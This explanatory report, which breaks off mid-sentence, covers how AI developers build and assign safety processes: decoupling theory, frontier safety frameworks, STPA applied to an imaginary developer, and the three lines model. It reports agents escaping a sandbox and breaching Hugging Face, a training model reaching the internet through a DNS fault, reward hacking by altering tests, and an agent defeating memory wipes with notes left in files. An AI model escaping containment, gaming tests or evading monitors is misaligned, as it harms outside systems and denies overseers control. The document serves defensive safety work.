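# How AI developers organise safety processes to match their stated goals

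## What it means for a safety process to fit its goal

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish safety goals for them, typically to keep the risk of severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, at an acceptable level. To reach these goals, developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, write policies, appoint officers, set up committees and test their models. A safety process is a repeated set of tasks, with owners and decisions, that is meant to serve a safety goal. It fits that goal if carrying out the tasks achieves it. Most of the concepts for judging such arrangements at AI developers come from organisation theorists, who have studied for decades how similar ones fail in schools, hospitals, mines and supply chains. The evidence on AI developers is newer and more limited.

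### Goals, tasks, offices and responsibility

A stated goal is the purpose an organisation publicly gives for its safety work. A task is a piece of work that someone must do to achieve that goal. An office is a position or body, such as the post of fire warden or a safety committee, with set duties and powers that do not depend on who holds it. The holder of an office is responsible for a task if they must do it or make sure others do, and must answer for the result.

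Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe an organisation's formal structure as a blueprint that lists its offices, departments, positions and programs. The goals and policies that link these elements amount to a theory of how the organisation's activities fit together and what they are for. The word "theory" is useful because every process rests on a claim about cause and effect, which may be wrong.

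For example, a warehouse owner might want everyone to get out alive if there is a fire. The owner derives four tasks from this goal: keep the exits clear, test the alarm, hold evacuation drills, and fix any problems found. A fire warden holds the office responsible for keeping the exits clear. The warden's process is to walk past every exit on Monday mornings, write down anything blocking it, and have it moved.

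Any of these links can fail on its own. The list of tasks may lack one that the goal needs because nobody thought of the forklift batteries, which charge overnight beside the packing material. Two shift managers may each assume that the other tests the alarm. The warden may have a duty to report a blocked exit but no power to order the pallets moved, or may get half an hour for a round that takes two hours. The round may take place before the Monday afternoon deliveries that block the exits. The whole process may also run exactly as written and still fail because the exits open onto a yard whose gate the night guard locks at six, a problem that the warden's log would not show.

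### Rules that people ignore and rules that do not work

A policy–practice gap exists when an organisation has a rule and does not follow it. Meyer and Rowan gave the classic explanation of why this is so common. Societies share beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, modern accounts and a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted, whatever their effect on the work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings money, staff and protection from blame, while one that omits them looks negligent. For example, owners need "No Smoking" signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

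Following a general rule to the letter may slow a particular job or make no sense for it, and two rules with different origins may conflict. The organisation would lose legitimacy if it dropped the rule, so it keeps the rule on paper and lets the work depart from it. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling and list its signs. Managers leave the work to professionals without looking closely, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Goals become vague, or activities replace results, as when hospitals count patients treated and pay little attention to cure rates.

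Their paper is theoretical, uses illustrations instead of measurements, and takes no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. A gap of this kind does not prove bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons, some intentionally and some without planning to. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, describes how a gap can arise unplanned when several teams see responsibility as shared and none has a clearly defined role.

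Meyer and Rowan also offer a reason to expect decoupling in AI safety. They place organisations on a scale by how easily outsiders can evaluate their output. Efficiency decides which organisations survive when evaluation is easy, but outsiders have to trust an organisation's structure when they cannot appraise its output. An AI developer probably sits at both ends of the scale. Customers can see whether a model writes good code, but they have almost no way to see whether it has become less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. If the theory is right, a developer's safety work is more likely to become ceremonial than its product work.

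Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the long focus on broken rules had obscured a more common and more consequential problem, the means–ends gap, in which people follow a rule but the rule does not achieve its goal. The warehouse with the locked gate has this fault. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case. Nestlé made substantive efforts to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including local training, but many years after it put the system in place, these efforts had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

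A compliance check would probably miss this, because it only compares what people did with what the rule requires, such as whether the monitoring system exists and whether staff attended the training. People can meet every requirement of a rule that doesn't work. Finding out whether it works requires measuring the outcome and having some way to trace that outcome back to the rule. When the harm is rare and severe, even outcomes provide little evidence for a long time. For example, the warehouse with the locked gate has the same record of zero deaths as a safe warehouse until the fire.

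Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, describes the conditions under which means–ends gaps are common. He calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see which practices prevail, link policies causally to outcomes, and measure results. He examines voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber or fish, and the studies he reviews disagree on whether these standards help at all.

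AI safety fits the description at least as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews how developers plan for, identify, analyse, evaluate and mitigate risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It sorts the unsolved problems by type. Some come from poor implementation of practices that experts agree on, which is a gap between policy and practice. Others exist because experts have no scientific consensus on what to do, or because emerging AI practice conflicts with established risk management. In those cases a developer could follow its own procedure faithfully and still have little reason to believe that it works.

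Wijen argues that closing one gap can widen the other. To stop firms from adopting a standard only in name, its designers write concrete and uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". Such rules are easy to verify, but they suit complicated and varied situations badly and leave the people applying them little room for judgement. Wijen thinks designers can reduce this trade-off, for instance by getting adopters to take on the goal as their own and by allowing separate rules for particular contexts, but he does not think they can remove it.

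Athanasopoulou and colleagues offer some evidence on what helps. They used 81 interviews and 70 documents to compare four large companies (two in mining, one in water supply and one in tobacco) that faced similar outside pressure. In the two with small means–ends gaps, staff kept finding out what was happening at particular sites and changed their practices accordingly. The two with large gaps concentrated on making practices consistent across the company. This finding fits Wijen's argument, but four cases cannot show how general the pattern is, and the researchers judged success partly by whether managers and intended beneficiaries believed that a scheme had worked. They also acknowledge that outsiders find an experimental approach harder to evaluate than a uniform one.

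Adding more process has drawbacks, though it is a tempting response to unclear results. Bromley and Powell expect organisations that monitor activities of uncertain effect to become more complex, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that, in companies that use AI, each new layer of compliance, audit, legal or ethics review spreads authority more thinly, so formal governance can grow while actual control weakens. This is a conjecture that still needs testing.

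### The stages of AI development

Judging whether a check comes at the right time requires knowing roughly how developers build a model. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numerical settings, first using very large collections of text and other data, and then often through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure reinforces whatever earned reward. An RL environment is one such task together with an automatic score. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the test that a program should pass instead of fixing the program.

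In evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The model can often run code or use tools during both training and evaluation, and developers usually confine this activity to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before any public release. External deployment makes it available to customers or the public.

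The stages of development overlap. A developer may evaluate a half-trained model, let employees use it while training continues, and keep testing after release. A model can therefore act on real computers well before anyone outside the company has access to it. A process with its only serious check just before release would come too late to prevent harm during this earlier use.

### Frontier safety frameworks

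A developer sets out its safety process mainly in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the developer tracks, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as limiting access or changing how the model responds.

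These frameworks originate in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. According to the version on a discussion forum, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

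Anthropic credited METR with originating the framework that inspired its approach, although Anthropic published first. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the first version of the company's policy to 19 September 2023, and METR's proposal is dated 26 September, but METR had already been consulting with several parties on the idea.

METR hoped that adopting such a policy would reliably signal that a developer would notice danger and react to it. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, this signal value also makes it attractive to adopt a policy in name only. METR anticipated part of this problem in its proposal, where it asked how a developer ensures that people carry out the commitments as intended and how outsiders can verify this.

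METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frontier AI safety policies, that four more joined later, and that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not yet done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, so the gap between their commitments and their practice is publicly visible.

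All twelve published frameworks include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often evaluations take place, and eight give conditions for halting development. These counts cover only what companies wrote down, so they don't show whether staff follow the frameworks, let alone whether following them keeps risk acceptable.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher and dating from February 2026 onwards. Readers might see these revisions as perpetual reform, following Bromley and Powell, or as a company learning and adapting, following Athanasopoulou and colleagues. To tell which, they would need to know whether each change followed from evidence about how the previous rule had performed.

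The pressure to comply is also rising. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. This legal duty should narrow the gap between policy and practice. If Wijen is right, it may also draw developers towards commitments they can easily prove they have met, even if others would reduce risk more.

### Five questions for judging a process

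Someone who must set up a safety process, or judge one, can begin with five questions.

1. Does the list of tasks include everything the goal needs? The way to find out is to work backwards from the harm. For each route by which a model could cause it, some task should stand in the way. If a route has none, everyone can obey every rule and the harm can still occur.

2. Does every task have an owner? The owner needs the power to carry the task through as well as a name on a chart, including the power to halt other people's work where the task calls for that. People tend to skip tasks that nobody owns, so a missing owner is a common start of a policy–practice gap.

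3. Does each task come at the stage where it can still prevent the harm? An evaluation in the week before public release is too late for damage that a model could do during training or internal deployment.

4. Does the owner have the resources? For AI these include skilled people, time before the decision falls due, and computing power, since a thorough evaluation may run a model many thousands of times on hardware that other teams also want.

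5. Has anyone tested whether the tasks, done as written, have the intended effect? Logs and sign-offs cannot settle this. In the warehouse it would take a drill after dark in which everybody walks all the way to the street, and the first person to reach the gate would find the fault. The counterpart for an AI safeguard is a serious attempt to defeat it, by people who have the skill to succeed and are free to report that they did.

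## Turning a stated goal into specific safety tasks

Someone has to break a goal such as "keep severe risk acceptable" into tasks before anyone can carry it out, and any task they fail to think of will have no owner, budget or check. Safety engineers usually work backwards from the harm. They state the outcome they want to avoid, list the conditions that can lead to it, specify what must be true to prevent each condition, and write tasks to keep it true. AI developers mostly use a shorter method that starts from what a model can do, and the two methods miss different things.

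### Working backwards from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a well-developed method for the longer route. The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook, and it is widely used in aviation, rail and car making. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains STPA's premise that harm occurs when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. These controls include a manager's instructions as well as automatic blocks.

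Brackley is an imaginary developer with 400 employees. It trains a large model, tests it in sandboxes, lets its engineers use it to write code, and sells access to it. Its published goal is that no model acts on outside systems without authorisation. Brackley first has to define "outside systems" and "authorisation". It decides that an outside system is any computer it does not run itself, and that an action is authorised only if a named person approved that kind of action on that system beforehand, with the system owner's consent where needed.

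STPA has four steps. In the first, the analyst names the losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For Brackley these include a stranger's stolen data or a hospital's broken server. The analyst then lists the hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. This definition directs attention to what the developer can control. Brackley cannot fix the hospital's weak passwords, but it can decide whether its model has a route to the hospital. It finds five hazards:

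- A model has a route to outside systems that nobody approved.
- A model with approved access uses it for something else.
- A model oversteps its authorisation and staff do not know.
- Staff know, but they stop the model too late.
- The safeguards suit an earlier, weaker model.

The last of these comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applies STPA to a generic developer whose staff use an AI coding agent. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that safeguards must always match the model's actual abilities. The paper then adds a second constraint for when the first one fails, which requires the developer to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. Without the second constraint, Brackley would have tasks for preventing a mismatch but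 none for responding to one.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows which people and systems give instructions to which others, and what information comes back. At Brackley, researchers launch runs, a launch system gives each run its permissions, a gateway allows or blocks network traffic, and a monitoring program alerts an on-call engineer. The drawing may reveal a missing connection, for example if the evaluation team built its own computing setup and the monitoring program receives nothing from it.

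OpenAI had a similar gap. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their sandbox and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published the following month, disclosed that OpenAI's monitoring had focused on internal deployment and the most advanced RL training, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

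In the third step, the analyst identifies four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. One control action at Brackley is "stop the run". The engineer may fail to stop it, or may stop it halfway through an authorised repair of a customer's database and leave the database broken. The stop may come after the data has left, or it may last ten minutes and end before anyone has found the route. The analyst does not yet consider how likely any of these cases is or whether a safeguard already exists.

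The method is good at finding harmful interactions between parts that each work correctly. Mylius analysed an agent that might leak a company's secrets. Software regularly wipes the agent's memory so that it cannot carry plans from one task to the next, but the agent also has ordinary access to a file store. One unsafe action he lists is the agent leaving notes for itself in the files, which defeats the wipe.

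In the fourth step the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. For a shutdown that comes too late, Carlucci and colleagues describe a decision procedure that takes too long and a warning that waits in a queue. At Brackley the engineer might see the alert within minutes but need approval from the head of research, who is on a flight. The remedy is to change the procedure, but a search for faulty components would be unlikely to suggest this, because nothing has broken and everyone has followed the rules.

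### Brackley's eight tasks

Brackley uses its hazards and scenarios to write eight tasks. Each task has a test that it can fail, because any amount of monitoring would satisfy a task such as "monitor models closely".

| Task | Condition it addresses | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation register: record which outside actions each run may take | Nobody can say what a model may do | Each month a reviewer picks 30 current runs at random. Every run has an unexpired entry with a named approver, and its live permissions match the entry. |
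| Isolation: block every route that is not in the register | A model has an unapproved route out | Every quarter, and after each network change, skilled testers and Brackley's strongest model try to reach a decoy server from every type of sandbox. None succeeds. |
| Access limits: restrict what a model can do through approved routes | A model misuses approved access | Testers send 200 forbidden requests through approved routes. The gateway blocks all of them. |
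| Model conduct: train the model to stay within its authorisation | A model tries to overstep | In 3,000 simulated jobs where overstepping would raise its score, the model never does so. |
| Monitoring: watch every run that uses tools | Staff do not know | Testers plant 100 unauthorised actions across all types of run, including at night. At least 95 raise an alert within 15 minutes, and no type of run lacks coverage. |
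| Stopping: halt a suspect run | Staff act too late | In unannounced drills, half of them at night, the run stops within 30 minutes of the alert every time. |
| Requalification: repeat the tests when the model or its tools change | Safeguards suit a weaker model | A tester tries to launch an untested model version, and a tested version with a new tool. The launch system refuses both. |
| Incident repair: warn those affected and close the route | Harm continues or recurs | In an exercise, staff reach the affected system's owner within 24 hours and add the route to the isolation tests within seven days. |

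Brackley chose these numbers itself. Another developer could choose different ones, but it should be able to give a reason for each. Brackley's reason for the conduct test is statistical. If a model oversteps in none of *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. If Brackley runs 200,000 jobs a week, a perfect test result is still compatible with nearly 200 attempts to overstep each week. The calculation also assumes that the simulated jobs resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. The conduct test therefore cannot replace isolation or monitoring.

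For monitoring and stopping, what matters is the total time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

OpenAI has released some figures for these terms. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the Hugging Face incident with the company's new monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a central control then stops further model output within 35 seconds. On these figures, output would stop about an hour after the agents left the sandbox, compared with the more than 30 hours they took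 to breach Hugging Face.

That is a wide margin, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied. Other attacks could be much faster. If a model with a valid password can delete a customer's files in five minutes, Brackley's 45 minutes for detection, decision and shutdown are too long, and only isolation and access limits can prevent the loss.

Isolation can fail too. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the live internet. According to Business Today, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Developers therefore have reason to keep monitoring even when isolation tests find no problems, and to repeat those tests after every network change.

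### The shorter chain in published frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks usually move from a risk category to a capability threshold, then to an evaluation, a safeguard and a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes all five. Its tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must offer a plausible route to severe harm and be measurable by evaluations. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

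Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It can reach Critical, for instance, by finding unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Automated evaluations with preset score levels indicate whether a model may have crossed a threshold, and slower studies with experts can check the result. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

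OpenAI derives safeguards through a short process that resembles STPA. For a particular proposed deployment, staff identify the ways severe harm could occur, choose safeguards for each, and set a method and a pass mark for measuring whether each safeguard works. They mostly do this once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, did not specify the safeguards that a Critical model would need. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. In the meantime,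 OpenAI had paused many Astra workloads and let others continue under its strictest security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, the first for any of its models, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later with stronger protections. OpenAI kept adding rules outside the framework. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, and said a framework to codify such practices was still in preparation. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move to external use.

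In this case, OpenAI's practice moved ahead of its written policy, whereas practice usually lags behind. That is better than ignoring a rule, but it meant outsiders could not compare OpenAI's conduct in August with a Critical standard fixed in advance, because the company was still working out its requirements while the model that needed them was already in training.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows much the same chain. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches one. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also applies to large-scale internal deployment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each threshold to a set of security and deployment measures, called an AI Safety Level, that had to be in place before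 the company could proceed. Version 3.0, from February 2026, still has capability thresholds but ties them less closely to a halt.

### What each method misses

In the threshold chain, evaluation is mainly a source of information, but it can also cause harm. To learn what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. This makes sense as measurement, but it means running the model in its most dangerous form. In an STPA analysis, the evaluation is another process that can harm outsiders, so analysts identify hazards and controls for it too.

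Thresholds can also direct attention away from models that fall below them. OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical designation, the highest cyber level, but according to Axios a different unreleased model, which OpenAI had not rated Critical, breached Hugging Face. Requiring that a capability be measurable before it gets a threshold has a similar effect. OpenAI lists the ability to act over long periods without human direction, and the tendency to undermine safeguards, as research categories partly because the evaluations or the accounts of how harm would occur are not yet mature. OpenAI studies these risks and applies some conditional safeguards, but sets no thresholds for them.

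STPA cannot establish how capable a model is. An evaluation might show whether a chatbot gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, but a diagram of Brackley's offices cannot. A threshold also lets a developer begin expensive security work before a model needs it, and lets outsiders compare the stated trigger with the published result.

STPA also does not rank what it finds. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no priorities, because severity and likelihood estimates need operating data that developers do not publish. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw different control structures from the same material and find different hazards. STPA concentrates on flaws in the design of controls, so they needed a separate method to study how sound controls decay through ordinary use, for example as exceptions to a rule pile up.

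Neither application to frontier AI shows that STPA makes a developer safer. Mylius worked from a published scenario, while Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had a language model propose many of the candidate causes. The evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from another field, service reliability. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. If true, that is little work for the benefit, though it is easier to see in hindsight which defects mattered.

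Mylius proposes using STPA to check the coverage of thresholds and evaluations, which seems a sensible way to divide the work. According to Mylius, developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting but no systematic way of finding hazards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks without naming a method. Brackley can use STPA to write its tasks, and use capability evaluations in its requalification task to decide when the tests must become harder.

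OpenAI has since suggested a threshold closer to the hazards in Brackley's list. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the company wants the first industry-wide limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a limit would depend on the state of this safeguard as well as the model's power.

### Changing the goal instead of the process

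Suppose Brackley's testers plant 100 unauthorised actions and monitoring catches 60. Brackley can improve its monitoring, or it can reword its goal to "no model causes serious damage to outside systems", in which case most of the 40 missed actions would no longer count as failures. Rewording takes much less work, and it is sometimes right, because the original goal may be impossible to meet or may direct effort at the wrong thing. But the new goal needs a justification that would have been convincing before the failed test.

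OpenAI changed one such goal in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. Version 2 of its framework dropped the low and medium levels because, OpenAI said, they had played no operational part in the work. The new rule lets the company release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised its clearer risk categories. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. The objection seems fair, because two reviewers could look at the same evidence, disagree about whether a risk is sufficiently low, and both be following the rule.

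Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities, which was the central idea of METR's original proposal. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and adds periodic Risk Reports and a published safety plan called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

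Anthropic's main argument was that safety depends on what all leading developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that a company may be unable to achieve some of the protections needed at higher capability levels without government help, especially security against the most capable states. On this view, Anthropic might have been unable to keep its old promise, or keeping it could have done harm.

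The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when rivals are close. An exception for that situation makes the promise much weaker. It also makes the decision depend on the company's own judgement of its lead, which outsiders can hardly check. If every developer reasons in the same way, none of them stops, even if all would prefer a general halt. A published plan and regular reports give outsiders more information, but they do not commit the company to acting on it in any particular way.

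OpenAI has a similar exception with more conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

Two pauses at OpenAI later in 2026 bear on Anthropic's argument but don't settle it. In the summer, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and after the September breach it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. A leading developer can therefore pause alone for a short time, but it is unclear whether it would do so for six months. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which is close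 to Anthropic's reasoning.

A developer that changes a goal can at least make the change easy to judge by publishing the old and new wording side by side, with a list of the tasks and tests that the change removes or loosens. In Brackley's case, the list would show that the monitoring test had become easier to pass.

### How the law binds a developer to its own framework

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If such a developer fails to publish a framework or follow it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

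The Act sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer's safety measures can lawfully fall short of its stated goals. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer can therefore lower a goal openly more easily than it can quietly ignore one.

It therefore matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has written a separate one, the Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under the California Act and the public summary of the one it maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The two documents differ considerably in scope.

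| | Preparedness Framework (version 2) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
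| Models | Frontier models planned for release, major new agents even if only for internal use, and selected models still in development | Models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, for risks from evading oversight |
| Strictest response | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | Do not deploy until the remaining risk is acceptable |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm and much smaller disasters, though OpenAI describes its levels for harmful manipulation and most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. The document covers less of the earlier stages of development. For example, its assessment process does not clearly cover an unreleased model that breaks out of a sandbox during an evaluation, as happened in July 2026, although OpenAI's incident response plan could still apply.

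The top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the wording of the Critical threshold almost exactly but omits the rule to halt development. OpenAI names this document as its framework under the Act, so the legal duty to comply most clearly covers its contents. The halt rule appears to remain a voluntary promise, though a court could interpret the duty more broadly because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

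## Deciding who is responsible and who can stop the work

Brackley has eight tasks and a test for each, but it has not yet decided who carries them out, who questions that person's judgement, or who may halt a training run when a test goes badly. Banks have long had to make the same decisions about their own risks, and most proposals for AI developers adopt the banks' approach.

### The three lines model

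The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known version of the three lines model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line consists of the people who run the activity that creates a risk and therefore have to manage it. In a bank, these include traders and their managers. The second line helps the first with expertise, but also monitors it and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board of directors.

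At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers and engineers. Responsibility would start with each project's research lead, pass up through the managers of broader research areas, and end with the executive who runs research or product development. They would do most of the safety work, such as testing models and training them to refuse dangerous requests, because they know the systems best. The second line would be a chief risk officer with a team, reporting to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The auditors would report to the board so that the executives whose work they examine could not suppress the findings.

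The arrangement makes gaps easier to see, because someone has to write down who covers each risk. It also means the person who wants to finish a training run is not the only one who judges whether it is safe.

Banks' experience shows that the three lines of defence model can go wrong in several ways. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) point out that first-line staff often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Second-line staff may work so closely with the profit-makers that they adopt their attitudes, or may lack the skill to challenge them. They may also see only what first-line staff choose to show them. Other critics fear a false sense of security, since staff in each line can assume that another line will catch the problem.

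There is little evidence that the model reduces risk, and there seem to be no good studies of its effect. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said that their organisation followed it, but popularity is weak evidence that it works. Internal audit alone has slightly better support. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was small and the survey measured perceptions.

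SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, uses a similar division of responsibility. A risk owner decides what to do about a risk and answers for the result, others oversee and challenge the owner, and auditors check them all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) turns this scheme into scoring criteria, with separate items for decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, and board oversight.

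### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) contains the most detailed official version. Developers can sign it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates, and hand parts of the job to the managers below them.
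- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work. That executive must not also be in charge of research or product development.
- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, tells the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate, with help from outside assessors where appropriate.
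- **Oversight.** A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the whole process.

A developer that follows all of this counts as meeting the requirement, but developers may choose a different arrangement that suits their structure. Smaller companies have lighter duties.

The rule about the monitoring executive is the most demanding part. A company can easily appoint a risk officer, but it may be tempted to choose someone who already runs research, since that person understands the models and has authority over the staff. The Code treats the two jobs as incompatible because the risk officer has to question research decisions. The allocation does not explicitly give any of the four parties the power to halt a training run, so a developer has to add that itself.

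### Brackley's responsibility table

Brackley appoints a chief safety officer to challenge the owners of all eight tasks. It also appoints an internal auditor, who reports to the board and examines everyone, including the safety officer. Its first draft of the remaining roles is below.

| Task | Owner | Can the owner stop a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation register | Head of research operations | Yes, by withdrawing the run's entry |
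| Isolation | Head of infrastructure | Yes, by closing the network route |
| Access limits | Head of infrastructure | Yes, by revoking permissions |
| Model conduct | Head of research | Yes |
| Monitoring | Head of security | No, but this task only requires an alert |
| Stopping | On-call engineer | No, the head of research must approve |
| Requalification | New model version: head of evaluations. New tool: no one | For new versions only |
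| Incident repair | Head of security | Not needed, because the run has already stopped |

The requalification row is missing an owner for tool changes. Brackley originally wrote the task as "repeat the tests when the model or its tools change" and put the head of evaluations beside it, so the row looked complete. The head of evaluations tests every new version of the model, but the product team adds the tools. She assumes the product team will ask for a test when it adds one, and the product team assumes her regular tests cover tools. One Thursday an engineer connects the model to a web browser. The safeguards passed their tests the week before, but nobody has tested them with the browser connected.

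Brackley could have found this by asking the two teams separately who repeats the tests after a new tool arrives. If each team names the other, nobody is responsible for the task, whatever the chart shows. The fix is to make the head of evaluations responsible for tool changes and have the launch system block any tool without a test record.

The stopping row has an owner without the power to do the job. The on-call engineer still needs permission from the head of research, who may be out of reach. There is a further problem even when the head of research answers the phone. Stopping makes sense when

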